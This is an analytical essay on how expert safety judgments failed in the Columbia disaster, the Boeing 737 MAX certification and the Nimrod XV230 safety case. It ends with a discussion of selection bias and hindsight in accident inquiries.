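Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. While Columbia was in orbit, a Debris Assessment Team had tried to work out how serious the damage was.

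The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the team's main tool, a Boeing model called Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter's underside. Engineers had tested it with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. They called it conservative because, within its validated limits, it predicted more damage than occurred. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 10 by 6 by 20 inches, or 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. The analysts' estimates during the flight work out to 800 and 1,920 cubic inches, and the larger is 640 times the volume of that test piece, the maximum ratio given in the report.

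The equation has no built-in size limit. If the shape, speed and materials stay the same, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter of the debris, so going from 2 inches, the top of the validated range, to the 6 inches used for Columbia triples the predicted depth.

The Crater equation predicted that the foam had penetrated deeper than the thickness of the tiles, which could expose the aluminium underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and does not account for the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason was reasonable, but the tests showed only that Crater overestimates damage from small debris. Nobody had checked whether it still does so at 400 times the volume.

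The engineer who ran the model had formal training and Boeing's certification, but had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it for this foam. A more experienced group in Huntington Beach, California, had previously performed or overseen such analyses, but Boeing had just finished moving the work to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the old group. An account of the engineer's relevant work would have revealed the limited experience with Crater, which a CV listing the certification might not.

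The judgment about the wing's leading edge was weaker still. The edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, for which engineers had a similar equation, tested in 1984 with cylinders of ice. The team's analysis indicated penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of its scenarios had the foam hitting the leading edge at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that the foam would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. However, 1,200 cubic inches of foam, at the density the analysts used, weighs about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much as an ice cylinder of the size used in the tests, which weighs about 0.07 pounds. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge.

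Team adequacy therefore failed, though less completely than these details suggest. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls the team "the right group of engineers", and by the fifth day of the flight it included specialists in tiles, carbon panels, heat and airflow. But it lacked experience with Crater and with debris this large. More experience with Crater would have helped only up to a point, because NASA's tools for evaluating such damage, including Crater, were inadequate, according to the inquiry's findings as listed by Spaceflight Now. The Huntington Beach engineers could not have obtained a reliable answer from Crater either, and could have helped most by saying so.

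The other two goals were not met either. The launch film did not show the impact clearly, and the team wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but NASA managers declined to request them. The mission managers heard the verdict, but nobody ever fully presented to them the assumptions and uncertainty in the leading-edge analysis.

Writing the pattern out would probably have shown the engineers the problem. The line for experience with debris of this size would have stayed blank, and they would have had to conclude that they could not tell without pictures. The managers are much less likely to have acted on that conclusion. They had shared their belief that the strike posed no safety issue before any analysis began, and Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said at a meeting on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight.

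Foam had come off the same part of the tank on an earlier mission, in October 2002. Managers then accepted a written rationale for continuing to fly, on the grounds that no foam loss had ever caused dangerous damage. During Columbia's flight, Ham reread that rationale and called it "lousy", though she had attended the meeting where managers accepted it and had not questioned it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, she was mostly concerned with what the rationale meant for the next launch.

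A short calculation shows how weak the rationale was. Investigators eventually identified six earlier flights on which foam came off that part of the tank. If every such loss had a 39% chance of destroying the orbiter, six in a row would still pass without disaster about 5% of the time. NASA had noticed only four of the six at the time, and four in a row would pass without disaster about as often even if each had a 53% chance of destroying the orbiter. Some of those pieces were also much smaller than the one that hit Columbia, so the earlier flights supported the rationale even less than these figures suggest.

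### The 737 MAX: what the evaluators did not know

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the control surface on the tail. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* gives the deaths as 189 and 157.

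When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft before its return to service, the first two safety issues it listed were that MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the airflow, and that it could reset and command the nose down again. A faulty sensor could therefore trigger repeated nose-down commands, each of which the pilots had to counter.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. After the crashes, it asked aviation authorities from several countries to review that certification, and they published the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains the panel's conclusion that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's proposed certification work on MCAS, because the agency's specialists knew too little about the function and had only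 limited involvement. The panel also found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

Input sufficiency failed because the information was incomplete. AVweb's *Review Panel* notes that nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. Even if each document accurately describes one part, a reader may still not learn what the whole can do.

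The assumptions about pilots were also inputs, and they were wrong. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later investigated and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Business Jet Traveler lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the report's findings. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* points out that Boeing expected pilots to deal with a malfunction of MCAS, a system they did not know about.

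Boeing could have measured how quickly pilots would respond, without relying on expert judgment. It could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, told them nothing about MCAS, triggered the fault together with the cockpit warnings it would cause, and timed them. An author who stated the assumption as a separate goal, "Pilots who have not heard of MCAS will counter repeated commands in time", would have found it hard to support with judgment alone. The pattern would probably have helped most here.

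The pattern might also have revealed a gap in the experts' conclusions. The FAA's certificate covered the aircraft and was not a conclusion about any one function in it. If nobody evaluated MCAS as a whole, someone looking for a signed conclusion that "MCAS, as installed, is safe" would not have found a proper one. But somebody would first have had to choose MCAS as the item to judge. People write these arguments for the parts they consider important, and the evaluators didn't know enough about MCAS to see that it was important.

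Whether a register of inputs would have exposed the missing information depends on why it was missing. If Boeing's engineers had just failed to pass on an update, listing each document with its version and comparing it with the current design would have caught the omission. The House investigators took a harsher view than the international panel. Plane & Pilot reports that they found a "culture of concealment" in which Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, customers and pilots. A developer hiding information can also leave it out of the register. The register would then only be a record of the failure, though a signed statement that the inputs were complete would at least show who was responsible.

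The team's adequacy was also in doubt. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the international panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the new design, and that there was evidence of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who had FAA authority to approve changes. More specialists with more time might have asked for the missing information, so the two failures are hard to separate.

The fleet also kept flying for more than four months between the crashes. If the certificate had required a review after certain events, such as any accident in which MCAS might have played a part, the FAA would have had to judge the function again before the aircraft carried more passengers. Investigations take time to establish a cause, so such a review has to start while the cause is only suspected, which makes the requirement expensive.

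### Nimrod XV230: a signature without a conclusion

The Nimrod was a British patrol aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan when escaped fuel met a hot-air duct, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Much of it concerns a safety case that was meant to find this kind of hazard. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

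BAE Systems did most of the analysis. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures can't be added together because some hazards were both, including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

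QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team, which had not read the reports carefully, then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated one of them, H73, "Tolerable".

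The verdict goal failed here, although a signed record existed and a clerk who compared it with the safety case would have found nothing wrong. The people who signed had not read the reports, so they could not have reached a conclusion about what was in them. The signature recorded only their consent to move on. The verdict goal is easy to check only if the record includes reasons that refer to the material, because people can sign without reading it.

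None of the three goals was met in this case. QinetiQ never read the inputs, and BAE Systems made matters worse by concealing what was unfinished. The team fell short because the ministry had a relatively junior person manage the project without adequate supervision. QinetiQ was a separate organisation, as the strictest independence rules require, which left it free to object but gave it no reason to examine the work. It never clarified its role, and Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

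A written pattern had a better chance of exposing the failure in this accident than in the other two. If a form had required QinetiQ to state why the risk from each hazard was acceptable and to cite the page that supported the answer, QinetiQ could not have completed it honestly without opening the reports. Even counting the open hazards, which requires no knowledge of aircraft, would have been enough to stop the signature.

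One objection is that the Nimrod safety case was already a structured document meant to expose hazards. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. People with that attitude could treat three more goals as paperwork too. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* covers the inquiry's list of common faults in safety cases, including self-fulfilling prophecies and audits that check only the process. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) was still warning the nuclear industry about "paper safety" eight years after the inquiry.

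An interview with somebody from outside the project would have been harder to fake, because an adviser who had read nothing could not have answered questions about H73 for long.

The British government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that ministers accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. They rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", which would have reminded authors to look for danger instead of confirming its absence. In April 2010 they set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, which gives somebody outside the project a standing reason to ask questions.

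### Selection and hindsight

Inquiries are held because something went wrong, so these cases cannot show how often expert judgments fail or how much a missing input or a weak team raises the risk. That would require comparing them with cases in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose experts give 1,000 favourable verdicts and 10 of them are wrong. Inquiries into those 10 find that the experts lacked important information in 9. That sounds damning, but its meaning depends on the 990 verdicts that were right:

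| Correct verdicts with information missing | Chance that a verdict is wrong if information was missing | Chance that it is wrong if nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 990 | 9 in 99, or about 9% | 1 in 901, or about 0.1% |
| 891 of 990 | 9 in 900, or 1% | 1 in 100, or 1% |

Missing information is a serious warning sign under the figures in the upper row, but a regulator can learn nothing from it under those in the lower row, where experts nearly always lack something and are usually right anyway. The inquiries would look the same in both cases. The good reasons to think that missing information matters come from how judgment works, not from counting accidents.

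Hindsight affects the details too. Investigators who know that foam destroyed the wing will notice every engineer who felt uneasy about foam. Engineers may have felt uneasy about many other things on many other flights, but nobody searched for those emails. The Columbia investigators counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, and some, such as a remark at an unrelated meeting, would have looked trivial at the time. In the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave also had to decide who was responsible. He judged people by the standards expected of them at the time, which reduces the effect of hindsight but can't remove it.

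Inquiries are themselves expert judgments. The Nimrod investigators had photographs and recording equipment, but most of the wreckage disappeared and enemy activity cut short their work at the site. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, and rejected the coroner's different finding. The majority party's staff prepared the House report on the 737 MAX. These limitations cast little doubt on the findings that matter most here. Whether QinetiQ read the reports does not depend on where the fuel came from. The international panel reached similar conclusions about the FAA's knowledge of MCAS a year before the House report.

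Claims about what would have happened otherwise are less secure. Haddon-Cave states that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Such a safety case would plausibly have identified the risk, since H73 was already on the list. But preventing the loss would also have required the ministry, which was under heavy financial pressure, to ground or modify the aircraft in time. Any claim that the expert-judgment pattern would have exposed these failures is similarly speculative.

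Regulators could get better evidence by checking a random sample of past expert judgments, most of them about systems that have never had an accident, for the same defects. They would check whether the team had relevant experience and the current documents, and whether whoever signed had read them. This would show how common the defects are when no accident has followed. It would also find some faulty judgments like those in the Nimrod safety case before an accident.
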